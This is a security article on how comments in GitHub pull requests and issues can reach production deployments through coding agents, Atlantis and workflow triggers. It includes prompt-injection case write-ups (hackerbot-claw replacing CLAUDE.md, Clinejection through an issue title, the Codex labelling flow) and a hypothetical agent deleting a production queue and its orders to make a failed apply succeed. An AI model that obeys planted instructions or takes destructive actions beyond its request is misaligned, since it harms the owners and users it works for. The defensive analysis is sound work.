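Codex Action's `allow-users` setting lets a team list who may start the agent. The action also passes the agent's final message to later steps of the workflow. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow from OpenAI's own Codex repository in which the agent chose labels for a new issue and a separate job applied them. Similarly, if a later job in shop-infra deployed whenever the agent's message was "ready", the agent could trigger a release without holding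 any deployment credential.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a newer way to build workflow agents. A team describes the task in ordinary language in a Markdown file, and GitHub's tool turns that file into a standard workflow file. According to GitHub (2026), the workflow therefore uses the team's existing runners and policies. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the tool left public preview on 28 October 2026.

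The Markdown file begins with settings. An agent that helps shop-infra's engineers understand failed plans might have these:

```yaml
on:
  slash_command:
    name: explain-plan
    events: [pull_request_comment]
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
```

The agent starts when someone types "/explain-plan" in a pull request's thread. It can read the repository but not change it. A separate, validated step posts its answer as a comment, the only kind of output listed here. Without the `events` line, the command would also work in issues and in pull request descriptions, including when someone edits a description.

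By default, only people with Write access or higher can use such a command. GitHub checks the commenter's role when the workflow starts and cancels the run if they don't qualify. The agent receives a version of the comment without suspicious links or unauthorised mentions of other users.

These defaults are stricter than those of many hand-written workflows, but a team can bypass them by accident. The protections don't cover write permissions that a team grants directly or jobs that it adds itself, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). Those jobs are likely to include deployment. GitHub's *ChatOps* lists "/deploy staging" among the uses for these commands, so the comment that starts the agent can also request a deployment.

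### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent may act under its own account or with the permissions of the person who called it, and GitLab's newest features include both. In November 2026, GitLab (2026) announced scheduled agent tasks that run under a dedicated service account with limited permissions, so GitLab's records separate the agent's actions from people's. But when someone mentions @GitLab in Slack, the agent works with that person's GitLab permissions.

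The second arrangement prevents a junior employee from using the agent to gain more access. But if the company used GitLab, an agent called by one of shop-infra's three deployers could do whatever GitLab lets that deployer do, so a deployer's casual request in Slack would carry more risk than the same request from a designer.

GitHub attributes a Copilot automation's pull requests and pushes to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve those pull requests. When a colleague's comment triggers the automation, GitHub still attributes the work to the creator, who may not have known it was running.

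### Defaults compared

The table shows defaults and options from 2026. Vendors change these often, so a team should check them again before it enables a product.

| Agent and date | Who may start it | Network access | Secrets within reach | What it can do to a pull request | Can its pushes start workflows without a person's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent (June to August 2026) | People with Write access | Limited by a firewall, which administrators can change | Secrets stored for agents | Comment, and push to one branch; can't approve or merge | No, unless an administrator turns off the approval |
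| Copilot automations (June to August 2026) | People with Write access, a schedule or another automation | Same as Copilot cloud agent | Same as Copilot cloud agent | What the chosen tools allow; can't approve or merge | No, unless an administrator turns off the approval |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows (May to November 2026) | People with Write access or higher | Depends on the workflow | Depends on the workflow | Read; separate jobs make the permitted changes | Depends on the workflow |
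| Claude Code Action (2026) | People with Write access, unless the workflow admits others | Depends on the tools and the runner | Whatever the job gives the runner | Comment, and push if the workflow allows it | Depends on the workflow |
| Codex Action (2026) | Depends on the workflow, which can list users | Depends on the sandbox and the runner | Whatever the job gives the runner | Depends on the workflow | Depends on the workflow |

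Bots need a separate check because a bot account can also have Write access. A team can test whether the agents in the table respond to bots by having a bot account ask each one a harmless question, as with Atlantis.

The entry "can't approve or merge" applies to Copilot cloud agent. Copilot code review, a separate product, has been able to approve pull requests since September 2026. The feature is off by default. If an administrator turns it on, its approvals count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and a new push cancels the approval.

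GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot code review can also review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. One Copilot product may therefore review a change that another wrote. A team that turns on Copilot approvals should check whether they count toward the required reviews in that case, since they might replace the independent human reviewer that the rule was meant to guarantee.

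Some agents can also merge pull requests. The Copilot desktop app, which GitHub released as a technical preview in June 2026, has a feature called Agent Merge. It follows a pull request through its checks and reviews and can merge it if the developer allows this, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026). In shop-infra, every merge starts a production deployment, so a developer who lets the agent merge also lets it deploy.

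### How many repositories use workflow agents

Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's code in September 2026 for workflow files that refer to the three main actions.

| Action | Workflow files |
|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | about 30,300 |
| Codex Action | about 2,200 |
| Gemini CLI Action | about 1,600 |

Claude Code Action accounts for almost nine in ten of these files. The figures count files, not repositories or runs, so a project with three such workflows counts three times, and an abandoned project still counts. They also don't show how many of the workflows start from a comment. Vendor-hosted agents such as Copilot cloud agent and Jules need no workflow file, so the search doesn't measure their use.

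Wang and colleagues searched for a wider range of AI actions and collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Their total is lower than the count for Claude Code Action alone, possibly because the two searches used different dates and methods. Both searches found thousands of workflows, so workflow agents are no longer rare.

Few of the underlying actions let a team choose who may start them. Of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues examined, 21 (2%) had a setting for this. That percentage makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because 301 of the actions did not use a language model and only 160 were agents that could act on a repository. But even if all 21 were among those 160, about seven in eight agents would lack the setting. The researchers used a language model to classify the actions, mostly from their published settings, so they could have missed checks built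 into the code. With most of these actions, a team that wants to restrict who can start the agent will have to add its own check to the workflow before the agent starts.

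## Tracing the routes from a comment to a deployment

A comment on a shop-infra pull request can lead to a deployment in five ways:

- The comment is itself a deploy command, such as "atlantis apply".
- The comment starts the coding agent, which holds a deployment credential and uses it.
- The agent posts a comment, adds a label or merges a pull request, and another program deploys in response.
- The agent pushes code, and a plan or a preview build runs it.
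- The agent changes the code, a person merges the change, and the merge deploys it.

Blocking one of these routes leaves the others open, so a team should list them all before it chooses controls.

### How to list every route

The routes are easiest to trace backwards from the running systems, because only a few programs hold credentials that can deploy, while people can word a comment in any number of ways.

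1. List every deployment credential and the machine that holds it. Include keys stored for agents and keys held by hosted services.
2. For each program that can use one of those credentials, list the events that start it.
3. For each event, list the people, agents and tokens that can cause it.
4. If a program can cause the event, find out what starts that program and whose text it reads. Repeat this until the chain ends at a person or at text from outside the company.
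5. Write down which setting would stop each chain today. A written policy doesn't count unless a setting enforces it.

A workflow's file lists the events in step 2 under `on:`. GitHub offers more than two dozen, and several don't look like orders to deploy, such as approving a pull request, adding a label or publishing a release. The team should also read the workflow files on unmerged branches because, according to GitHub, a push can start a workflow that nobody has merged.

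Workflow files don't show programs that run elsewhere, so the team also needs a list of the repository's webhooks and installed GitHub Apps. A GitHub App is an integration with its own account and permissions, and GitHub can notify the app's server about new comments. *TagDebt* (2026) describes one such bot, which helps developers manage shortcuts they have taken in their code. Only someone with permission to change the repository's settings can install it, but contributors with fewer permissions can then use it. If an app deploys code, the same arrangement would let people trigger deployments that they couldn't have set up themselves.

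Assume that shop-infra's agent is Claude Code Action, running on the team's own runner. Its repository token lets it comment, push and merge. The first two steps then produce this list:

| Program in shop-infra | Credential it holds | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Cloud account that can change production infrastructure | Webhooks about comments and pull requests |
| Production workflow | Key for releasing the shop's software | A push to the main branch, including a merge |
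| Preview workflow | Key for the test environment | Someone opens or updates a pull request |
| Coding agent | Cloud key that can also make changes | A comment that addresses the agent |

An engineer gave the agent its cloud key for running `terraform plan`, and nobody limited the key to reading.

### Direct commands and direct access

When someone comments "atlantis apply", the chain has a single link, because Atlantis obeys any commenter by default.

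An agent with a cloud key can change production without any deploy command. Suppose Priya's apply fails because a queue called "shop-orders" already exists. She asks the agent to fix the problem, expecting it to choose another name. Instead, the agent uses its key to delete the existing queue, along with the orders in it. Her next apply succeeds. The deletion request goes straight from the runner to the cloud provider, bypassing Atlantis, so no approval requirement on GitHub can stop it.

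### GitHub's rule on events made by automation

An agent without a cloud key can still deploy if another program acts on what the agent writes. GitHub blocks many of these chains because events that a workflow causes using the repository token usually don't start another workflow.

GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* illustrates this with two workflows that add the label "triage" to a new issue and differ only in their token. Adding the label starts any workflows triggered by labeling if the token is a personal access token, but not if it is the repository token.

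GitHub's stated reason for the rule is to stop workflows from starting each other in a loop. There are two exceptions:

- The events `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` always start a run. Teams use the first to start workflows by hand, and the second lets a program start one from outside GitHub.
- If the token opens, updates or reopens a pull request, GitHub prepares the workflow runs but holds them until someone with Write access approves them.

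GitHub announced the second exception in June 2026. Before that, pull requests from the account `github-actions[bot]` couldn't start tests, so people sometimes merged them untested, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). The Enterprise Server 3.20 edition of GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists only the dispatch events as exceptions, so companies that host GitHub themselves may still have the older behaviour.

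The dispatch exception is the more dangerous of the two for deployments. A program with the right permission can send a `workflow_dispatch` event, even if a team built the workflow as a "Deploy" button and assumed that only a person would press it. The permission to send `repository_dispatch` is easy to grant by accident because an agent needs the same permission to push code. Struyf, a developer who used the event to rebuild his website, needed a token that could write to the repository's contents. If shop-infra had a deployment workflow that started on `repository_dispatch`, the agent could start it without leaving a comment or label in the thread.

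This table applies GitHub's rule to the things an agent might do:

| What the agent does | With the repository token | With a personal token or another GitHub App's token |
|---|---|---|
| Comments ".deploy", and a workflow waits for that comment | No run | Run starts |
| Adds a label that a workflow waits for | No run | Run starts |
| Merges, and a workflow waits for pushes to the main branch | No run | Run starts |
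| Updates a pull request, and a workflow builds a preview | Run waits for approval | Run starts |
| Sends a dispatch event | Run starts | Run starts |
| Comments "atlantis apply", and Atlantis receives it by webhook | The rule doesn't cover this | The rule doesn't cover this |

### Other tokens and outside services

GitHub recommends the tokens in the right-hand column to teams that want one workflow to start another. Suppose shop-infra's engineers get tired of approving test runs for the agent's pull requests, so they replace the repository token with a personal token. The tests now start without approval, but the agent's comments, labels and merges can start workflows too.

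The team has to look in the workflow file to see which token each step uses. Checking whether a token belongs to a GitHub App isn't enough, because GitHub says the repository token is technically an app token too. Copilot cloud agent has its own approval rule, because GitHub treats it like an outside contributor to an open-source project.

The last row of the table matters most for shop-infra. GitHub's documentation says that events made with the repository token won't create a new workflow run, but it doesn't say that GitHub withholds the webhook. Atlantis isn't a workflow, so the team should expect an "atlantis apply" comment from the agent to reach it. The team can test this with the harmless "atlantis version" comment, but the agent has to post it from its usual workflow with its usual token, because a comment from an engineer's account wouldn't show whether the agent's comments reach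 Atlantis.

The same agent could therefore be harmless with one deployment tool and dangerous with another. If shop-infra used branch-deploy, which runs as a workflow, a ".deploy" comment made with the repository token would not start a deployment.

Labels need the same care as comments. For teams that can't avoid one risky type of workflow, Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) recommends running it only after someone with Write access has reviewed the pull request and added a label. This protection fails if an agent can add the label with a token that starts workflows. Datadog, which sells a scanner for such problems, also found that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow that was open to script injection or had a dangerous trigger.

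Some comments that start programs aren't visible in the thread. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined hidden text on GitHub that addresses AI systems and found that many projects use it to coordinate their own agents. In the largest group, with 1,084 findings, agents divided work among themselves this way. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim to a task, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the earliest claim wins. In another, a script uses a hidden marker to choose which Copilot agent handles an issue. Anyone who can comment can post the same markers, and a script that doesn't check the author will act on them. A team listing its comment commands should therefore search its scripts for the phrases that trigger them, rather than rely on what people remember typing.

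### Pushes and merges

Code that the agent pushes can run before anyone merges it. When the agent pushes to an open pull request in shop-infra, the preview workflow waits for approval because the agent used the repository token. But Atlantis plans the change immediately, and code in the pull request can run during the plan with the server's credentials. A team can turn off automatic plans, according to Atlantis, but anyone can still start one by commenting "atlantis plan".

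Anyone who approves the preview run also approves a deployment, even though the button's label refers only to workflows. The preview is a route to production if its key also works in production or if the test copy uses the production database.

The most ordinary route is a merge by a person, which releases the agent's change even if that person only meant to tidy up.

If the agent merges with the repository token, GitHub's rule only delays the release. The merge changes the main branch but doesn't start the production workflow. An hour later, Priya merges a spelling fix. Her merge starts the workflow, which releases the latest version of the main branch, including the agent's change. The records will list Priya's merge as the trigger, and she may not know that the other change was waiting. If an outside service deploys the main branch when it receives a webhook, there may be no delay.

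### Prompt-to-Agent and Prompt-to-Script

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways that text from strangers can pass through an agent and reach something that can do damage. In Prompt-to-Agent, the text enters the agent's prompt, and the agent may misuse its tools. In Prompt-to-Script, the text influences the agent's answer, and a later script acts on that answer.

Their example is the workflow that labelled new issues in OpenAI's Codex repository:

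1. Someone opens an issue, which starts the workflow. A setting lets any GitHub user start the agent this way.
2. The first job puts the issue's title and body into the prompt, next to the instruction to choose suitable labels.
3. The agent returns a list of labels as its final message.
4. A second job reads the message and adds those labels to the issue.

The Prompt-to-Agent risk arises in the second step, where the agent might take a sentence in the issue as an instruction and use its tools to follow it. The Prompt-to-Script risk arises in the fourth step, where the script acts on the message without checking it. A stranger who can influence the message can influence the labels, even if the agent has no permission to add any. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report.

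A wrong label on an issue is a small problem, but the same design is dangerous if the later job deploys. GitHub's rule on the repository token wouldn't prevent the deployment, because the later job is part of a run that has already started and needs no new event.

In an example workflow from Google, an agent read a batch of issues and returned labels and the number of the issue each label was for. A script checked the labels but not the numbers, so text in one issue could lead to a label on a different issue or on a pull request. More than a hundred other workflows had copied the example or a close variant. Google corrected it after the researchers reported the problem. In a repository where an outside service deploys pull requests with a certain label, checking only the label would leave a route from an issue to a deployment.

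### What the study found

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a program that looks for both flows by reading workflow files without running them. It marks text that an outsider could have written and follows it into prompts. If a prompt contains such text, the program treats the agent's answer as suspect and follows it into later scripts. Finally, it drops cases where a check keeps outsiders from starting the agent.

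The researchers ran it on all 13,392 workflows in their collection, and it reported 519 possible vulnerabilities. They reviewed each report by hand and judged 496 exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows, and the other 23 false alarms. Of the 496, 343 were previously unknown, and 153 had already been reported by other people but were still unfixed.

"Exploitable" here assumes an attacker who can open issues, submit pull requests and post comments, but can't change workflow files, settings, protected branches or secrets. The figure doesn't mean anyone had attacked these repositories. The researchers chose 187 of the unknown cases to report first, and had heard back about 26 when they wrote the paper. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of those.

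Most of the cases differ from shop-infra's situation:

| Feature of the 496 confirmed cases | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The text came from an issue's title or body | 429 | 86.5% |
| The text came from a comment or review | 24 | 4.8% |
| Prompt-to-Script | 419 | 84.5% |
| Prompt-to-Agent | 103 | 20.8% |
| The workflow used GitHub's `ai-inference` action | 393 | 79.2% |
| The workflow used Claude Code Action | 13 | 2.6% |

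Some cases involved both flows, so those two shares add up to more than 100%. The `ai-inference` action is simpler than a coding agent: it sends a prompt to a language model and returns the answer. Many of these workflows were copies of an old GitHub template that summarised new issues and unsafely put the model's answer into a shell command. These copies accounted for 93 of the 519 reports. GitHub had corrected the template in February 2026, but the copies kept the flaw.

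The study is therefore good evidence that teams trust a model's answer too readily. It is weaker evidence of how often a comment can misdirect a coding agent, because only 24 cases started with a comment or review. The sample also came from GitHub's code search, so we can learn little from it about private repositories like shop-infra.

General scanners are a poor substitute for this analysis. GitHub's CodeQL found only 76 of the 496 cases, even after the researchers told it which inputs were prompts, because it stopped at the prompt and didn't follow the answer into later scripts. The comparison favours TaintAWI because TaintAWI had found all 496 cases. When the researchers checked 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised, they found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed.

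### What the workflow files can't show

TaintAWI could read every workflow in shop-infra and still miss the route through Atlantis. It might find that a commenter can influence what the agent posts, but the workflow files don't show that a server elsewhere treats "atlantis apply" as a command. Copilot automations and the cloud provider settings that determine what the agent's key can do are also outside the repository.

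The researchers also acknowledge the opposite error, in which a route can look open in the files but fail in practice because a secret is missing or the repository has its own restrictions. Isbarov and colleagues ran attacks in live test repositories and found that the result often depended on details of the runner, such as what its sandbox hid and where it stored the repository token. A team should confirm the routes that matter most with a harmless test in a copy of the repository that has no production credentials.

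A clean report also wouldn't rule out accidents, because TaintAWI treats a workflow as safe if only trusted people can start the agent. In shop-infra, those trusted people might write "looks ready, ship it" when they mean to deploy next week.

### The routes in shop-infra

The table shows shop-infra with Atlantis' default settings and no branch protection.

| Route | Who can start it | What stops it now | What it can change |
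|---|---|---|---|
| A person comments "atlantis apply" | All 40 people | Nothing, once there is a saved plan | Production infrastructure |
| The agent uses its cloud key | 12 people can start the agent; the other 28 can influence it through their comments | Nothing | Anything the key can change |
| The agent comments "atlantis apply" or merges | The same 12, with influence from the other 28 | Nothing confirmed for the comment; after a merge, the release waits for the next merge by a person | Production infrastructure and the shop's software |
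| The agent pushes code that a plan or preview runs | The same 12, with influence from the other 28 | Nothing for the plan; one of the 12 must approve the preview | Anything the Atlantis server's credentials can change, and the preview environment |
| A person merges the agent's change | 12 people | Only that person's own judgement | The shop's software |

All forty people can change production by commenting "atlantis apply", although company policy names only three. The agent adds a 41st account that can start a production change, `github-actions[bot]`, which it shares with every other workflow that uses the repository token. Three machine credentials can carry out the change (Atlantis' cloud account, the production workflow's key and the agent's key), which brings the total to 44 identities.

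Closing one route reduces this number less than one might expect. Suppose the team lets only the three deployers give commands to Atlantis. Twelve people can still change production by merging. The other 28 can no longer order a change, but the agent still reads their comments and could act on them with its cloud key. Even if the team removes the key, a comment from one of the 28 could lead the agent to push Terraform code that runs during an automatic plan. To get down to three people, the team also has to restrict merging and keep production credentials away from unreviewed plans.

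## What has gone wrong when comments start automation

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began opening pull requests in other people's public repositories and trying to run its own code there. In repositories belonging to Akri, Microsoft and Datadog, it started a workflow by commenting "/version minor", "/format" or "/sync-metadata". In a fourth repository, it wrote "@claude" to call a coding agent.

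Sharma (2026) gives the fullest account of the campaign in *hackerbot-claw*. He co-founded StepSecurity, which sells a tool for monitoring runners, and his article advertises that tool throughout. Readers can check part of his account against the workflow files and build logs it cites, and against *When an AI agent came knocking*, in which Datadog employees Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe the attack on their company. They count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March.

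The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model. Datadog's timeline fits a program better than a person, because the attacker's command ran 17 seconds after the first pull request opened and 15 seconds after the second.

### Three workflows that obeyed a stranger

Akri, a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, had a workflow that raised the software's version number when someone commented "/version". It checked that the comment was on a pull request and contained the phrase, but not who had written it. It then fetched the pull request's code and ran a script from it, so anyone could alter the script in a pull request and run it by commenting. An attacker's altered script ran this way, but the workflow failed later when it tried to push its changes. Sharma reports no stolen credential or damaged code.

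Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent repository had a workflow that formatted code when someone commented "/format" on a pull request. The workflow copied the pull request's branch name into a shell command, and an attacker chose a branch name that the shell would run as a command. The pull request changed one character in one file, so a reviewer who read only the diff would have found nothing wrong. Sharma thinks the attacker's code probably ran, because a step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. The only damage he reports is a later formatting job that failed.

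At Datadog, the comment "/sync-metadata" started a workflow that copied documentation files. According to Sharma, any GitHub user could start this workflow. The attacker hid a shell command in a file name, and the workflow inserted that name into a shell script.

A rule limiting who may comment "/version", "/format" or "/sync-metadata" would have kept this stranger out of all three workflows, but two of them would still have treated a name as code. One of shop-infra's forty people, or someone using a stolen account, could pass the check and exploit that flaw.

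### What Datadog saw

Hamsen and colleagues give the times of the attack on 27 February.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 | The attacker opens the first pull request |
| 5:26:42 | The attacker's command runs but fails |
| 5:26:58 | Datadog receives an alert about the pull request |
| 5:44:30 | The attacker opens a second pull request |
| 5:44:45 | The command runs again |
| 5:46:45 | The attacker pushes a branch and a commit |
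| 16:28:00 | Datadog merges a fix |

The alert came from BewAIre, Datadog's system that uses a language model to look for malicious changes in pull requests. It took 33 seconds, but the command had already run. The second attempt came almost 18 minutes after the alert, and the workflow was still switched on. An alert that only notifies people can't protect a workflow that finishes in seconds. In shop-infra, a similar alert about an unwanted "atlantis apply" might arrive after the queue was gone.

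Sharma says Datadog made an emergency fix within nine hours, but according to Datadog's timeline it took eleven. The fix limited use of the command to the organisation's members and owners, stopped inserting file names directly into the script, and gave eight workflow files read-only access to the repository's contents.

Until then, the workflow's token could write to the repository. The attacker used it to push one branch containing a harmless commit, but could get no further because Datadog's organisation-wide rules required a pull request for any change to the main branch, restricted changes to release tags, and stopped workflows from creating or approving pull requests. Hamsen and colleagues also found no critical secrets at risk.

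Datadog's engineers reported that the attacker exploited a workflow but that other controls limited the damage. Their account is more precise than that of Datadog Security Labs, which later wrote that the company's controls had stopped the attack from succeeding. Controls other than Datadog's alerts protected the main branch, so a team that copied only the alerts would lack that protection.

### The reviewer that refused

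The fourth repository, Ambient Code's platform, used Claude to review pull requests. Its workflow had a setting that let any GitHub user start the review, and gave the job a token that could write to the repository. The software logged a security warning about the setting but continued to run.

The attacker opened a pull request that replaced `CLAUDE.md`, the team's instruction file for Claude. The new instructions were to alter the project's README, push the change and post a comment that the pull request was approved. Opening the pull request started one review, and the comment "@claude please review this PR thoroughly" started a second workflow. In a later pull request, the attacker disguised the instructions as ordinary review guidelines.

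Claude refused both times and posted a warning in each review. It also advised the maintainers to require their own approval for any change to `CLAUDE.md`. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. Sharma reports no loss, and the maintainers later disabled the workflow.

Sharma calls this detection the only defence that held in the whole campaign, but he overlooks Datadog's branch rules and a control that he describes himself. The workflow limited Claude to four commands, which let it view a pull request, read its diff, comment on it and list issues. Claude couldn't have edited the README or pushed anything, even if the planted text had fooled it.

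The agent could still have posted the false approval, because commenting was one of its four permitted commands. In shop-infra, the same agent could comment "atlantis apply", the command for applying planned Terraform changes, even though a team might consider an agent with these four commands almost harmless.

Datadog also faced two attempts that started with issues rather than comments. About two hours after attacking the first repository, the account opened both issues in another, where Claude sorted incoming issues. In one, the account told Claude to add a label to every open issue, and in the other, to edit the file that specifies who must review which code. Claude ignored both instructions and did its normal work.

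Four refusals are encouraging but too few to show how often Claude would refuse. Hamsen and colleagues cite the developer's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of misdirecting Claude Opus 4.6 at least once, and a 40.7% chance with the older Sonnet 4.5. An automated attacker can easily make 100 attempts, so restricting an agent's tools matters even when its judgement is good.

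### Trivy and the attacks that began with a pull request

The campaign did its worst damage through workflows that started when the attacker opened or updated a pull request, rather than through a comment. These workflows used GitHub's `pull_request_target` event, which gives a workflow access to the target repository's secrets even if a stranger sent the pull request. If the workflow runs code from that pull request, the stranger's code can reach the secrets.

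At awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go, the attacker made six attempts over 18 hours. The last two succeeded, and the final one sent the attacker's server a token with write access to the repository. At RustPython, a Python interpreter, the runner began to run a command hidden in a branch name, but an encoding error stopped it.

Aqua Security lost control of the repository for Trivy, its widely used security scanner. An attacker stole a personal access token and used it to make the repository private, rename it and leave an empty one in its place. The attacker also used the token to delete years of releases and push a suspicious file to a marketplace for code-editor extensions.

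Accounts differ on when the token was stolen. Sharma links the theft to a hackerbot-claw pull request on 28 February, 19 minutes before the attacker used the token to push a commit. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* points to an earlier pull request from another account, which was open for 61 seconds just after midnight on 27 February. The attacker's collection address last received data nine minutes after the hostile push, and BoostSecurity Labs thinks that data probably included the token. A Trivy maintainer who studied the audit logs also believed that one attacker was behind both accounts. The earlier date is better supported, and it means that a team can't judge its exposure from the pull requests that are still open.

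BoostSecurity's scanner found the weakness in Trivy's workflow in November 2025, three months before the attack. The token also gave far more access than one workflow needed. BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later* reports that at least 33 workflows across Aqua Security's repositories used it.

Aqua Security replaced the stolen credentials but didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time, so the attacker may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*. Then, on 19 March, someone published a malicious Trivy release and redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to code that stole credentials. If shop-infra's agent leaks a key, the team should therefore revoke every key the agent could reach before issuing replacements.

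### How many of the attacks worked

Sharma gives three different totals for the targets where the attacker's code ran: at least four of seven, at least six, and five of seven. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* also reports five of seven, but takes the figure from StepSecurity, so it is not independent confirmation.

There is clear evidence that the attacks on awesome-go, Akri, Trivy and Datadog succeeded, and Datadog employees confirmed theirs. The attack on Microsoft probably succeeded too, which would make five. RustPython's runner carried out part of the attacker's command but didn't download the rest of the program. Counting it would make six. The attack on Ambient Code failed.

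Only three of those six began with a comment, and none of the three led to a reported theft or a change in production. But an attack six months later makes it hard to call comment triggers a minor problem.

### A comment that published ten releases

On 28 August 2026, a stranger commented "npm publish" on a pull request in openapi-react-query-codegen, a project that generates code for web applications. The project's own release workflow then published malicious software to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. This is the closest public parallel to an unwanted deployment in shop-infra, because the comment started the release directly.

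SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes a workflow that any GitHub user could start by opening a pull request from a fork and writing the triggering comment. The workflow didn't check who wrote it. It fetched the fork's code and installed its dependencies, which ran a program supplied by the attacker. The same job had permission to request a short-lived publishing credential from npm, so the attacker's program could publish under the project's name.

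The attacker released ten versions between 20:00 and 20:21 UTC, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen*. Eight of them contained a program that looked for cloud, registry and developer credentials on the machines of people who installed the package. During that time, anyone who asked npm for the latest version got a malicious one. The package had roughly 150,000 downloads a week, though we can't tell from this how many people installed the malicious versions.

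Sharma (2026), in *openapi-react-query-codegen compromised through an exposed npm publishing workflow*, points out that the attacker needed neither a maintainer's password nor a long-lived npm token. The project had adopted short-lived credentials, as security guides recommend, which remove the risk that someone steals a stored key and uses it months later. These credentials didn't help here, because the workflow would obtain a new one for anyone who typed the right two words in a comment.

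The malicious versions also passed a check meant to expose fakes. npm can show a package's provenance, a signed record of where and how it was built. All ten releases had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The records were accurate, because the project's own workflow had published the packages, but they couldn't show whether a maintainer had intended to publish them. Similarly, a log entry such as "deployed by the production workflow" doesn't show whether anyone intended to deploy.

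Socket published its warning at 20:49 UTC, 28 minutes after the last release. The maintainer later confirmed publicly that the comment trigger was the cause, according to Corgea (2026). GitHub's branch-deploy action checks the commenter's role by default and would have rejected the stranger's comment.

### The earlier case of Rspack

The danger of such comments was known well before 2026. Rspack, a tool that bundles JavaScript code for websites, had a workflow that built a trial release when a comment contained "!canary". Praetorian's *Compromising ByteDance's Rspack using GitHub Actions Vulnerabilities* (May 2024) reported that someone who had never contributed to the project could use weaknesses in its workflows to steal secrets. The project fixed the problem.

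In December 2024, someone published a malicious version of Rspack anyway. According to the release notes, which Sonatype quotes, the attacker used a compromised npm token. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces the attack to a workflow in another project that also ran a pull request's code when a comment contained "!canary". The attacker obtained a GitHub token there that belonged to a maintainer who also had access to Rspack's organisation. The survey reports that the Rspack team confirmed this by email.

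The original fix was sound but covered only one repository. A company that secures shop-infra should also look for copies of the workflow in its other repositories, and for personal tokens that work in several of them.

Of the survey's 18 entries, Rspack's is the only one with a comment trigger as its root cause. Four others began with `pull_request_target`, and five with phishing. The survey covers only the cases its author could find and leaves out attacks on software that nobody else depends on, which would exclude most companies' internal infrastructure.

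### Cline: from an issue to a release

Cline, an open-source coding agent, had an unauthorised release in February 2026. It began with text sent to another agent through an issue rather than a comment.

Cline's maintainers used Claude to sort new issues. The workflow ran for any GitHub user who opened one, and it let Claude run shell commands and edit files. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how an attacker could turn that into control of Cline's releases:

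1. The attacker opens an issue whose title contains instructions for Claude.
2. Claude follows them and runs the attacker's commands on the runner.
3. Those commands tamper with files in a cache that GitHub lets workflows share to save time.
4. A nightly release workflow loads the tampered files, and the attacker's code steals its publishing credentials.

The issue-sorting workflow didn't hold the publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with the workflow that did, so keeping the two separate didn't protect the credentials. The nightly credentials could also publish ordinary releases. The weakness existed from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. Khan says he tested his method on a copy of the repository, in a note quoted by the AI Incident Database.

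The unauthorised release came eight days after the weakness was removed. According to the summary of Cline's post-mortem quoted on the link page *Postmortem* (2026), someone used a compromised npm token to publish version 2.3.0 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, alongside Cline. Cline published a corrected version by 11:23 a.m. and revoked the token.

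The release installed OpenClaw, which is not malicious, as Cline emphasises, but whoever held the token could have installed something worse on users' machines. *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* traces the token to the issue-sorting workflow, which Cline had removed without revoking the credential. Removing a dangerous workflow prevents later attackers from using it, but does not disable credentials already stolen through it.

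### Forged comments and the Atlantis advisories

Several published flaws in Atlantis could have let an attacker fake a comment, because its server treats any message with the correct webhook secret as genuine. None of the attackers described so far needed to do this.

GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Runatlantis/Atlantis package* lists a 2022 flaw in Atlantis versions before 0.19.7 that let an attacker work out the secret by measuring how long the server took to reject wrong guesses. Someone with the secret could send the server a false report that Priya had commented "atlantis apply". Her name might satisfy a check on who may apply, even though the comment would not appear in the pull request.

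A flaw published in August 2026 could have the same result. When a company sets up Atlantis as a GitHub App, GitHub sends the server a private key and a webhook secret. Atlantis didn't require a login on the page that handles this step, so an attacker who intercepted the exchange during setup could obtain both, according to OSV's *Atlantis GitHub App Setup Endpoint Returns App Credentials to Unauthenticated Callers* (2026). OSV's record lists version 0.47.1 as both affected and fixed, so a team should choose a later version and, if it has any doubt about its original setup, replace the key and the secret.

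GitLab also lists a flaw that made Atlantis write its GitHub tokens to its logs. Anyone who could read those logs could act on GitHub as Atlantis. If the app had permission to merge in shop-infra, someone with access only to the logs could start a production release. NVD's *CVE-2026-64679 Detail* describes another flaw, which concerns where Atlantis stores files on its server and doesn't affect who may apply.

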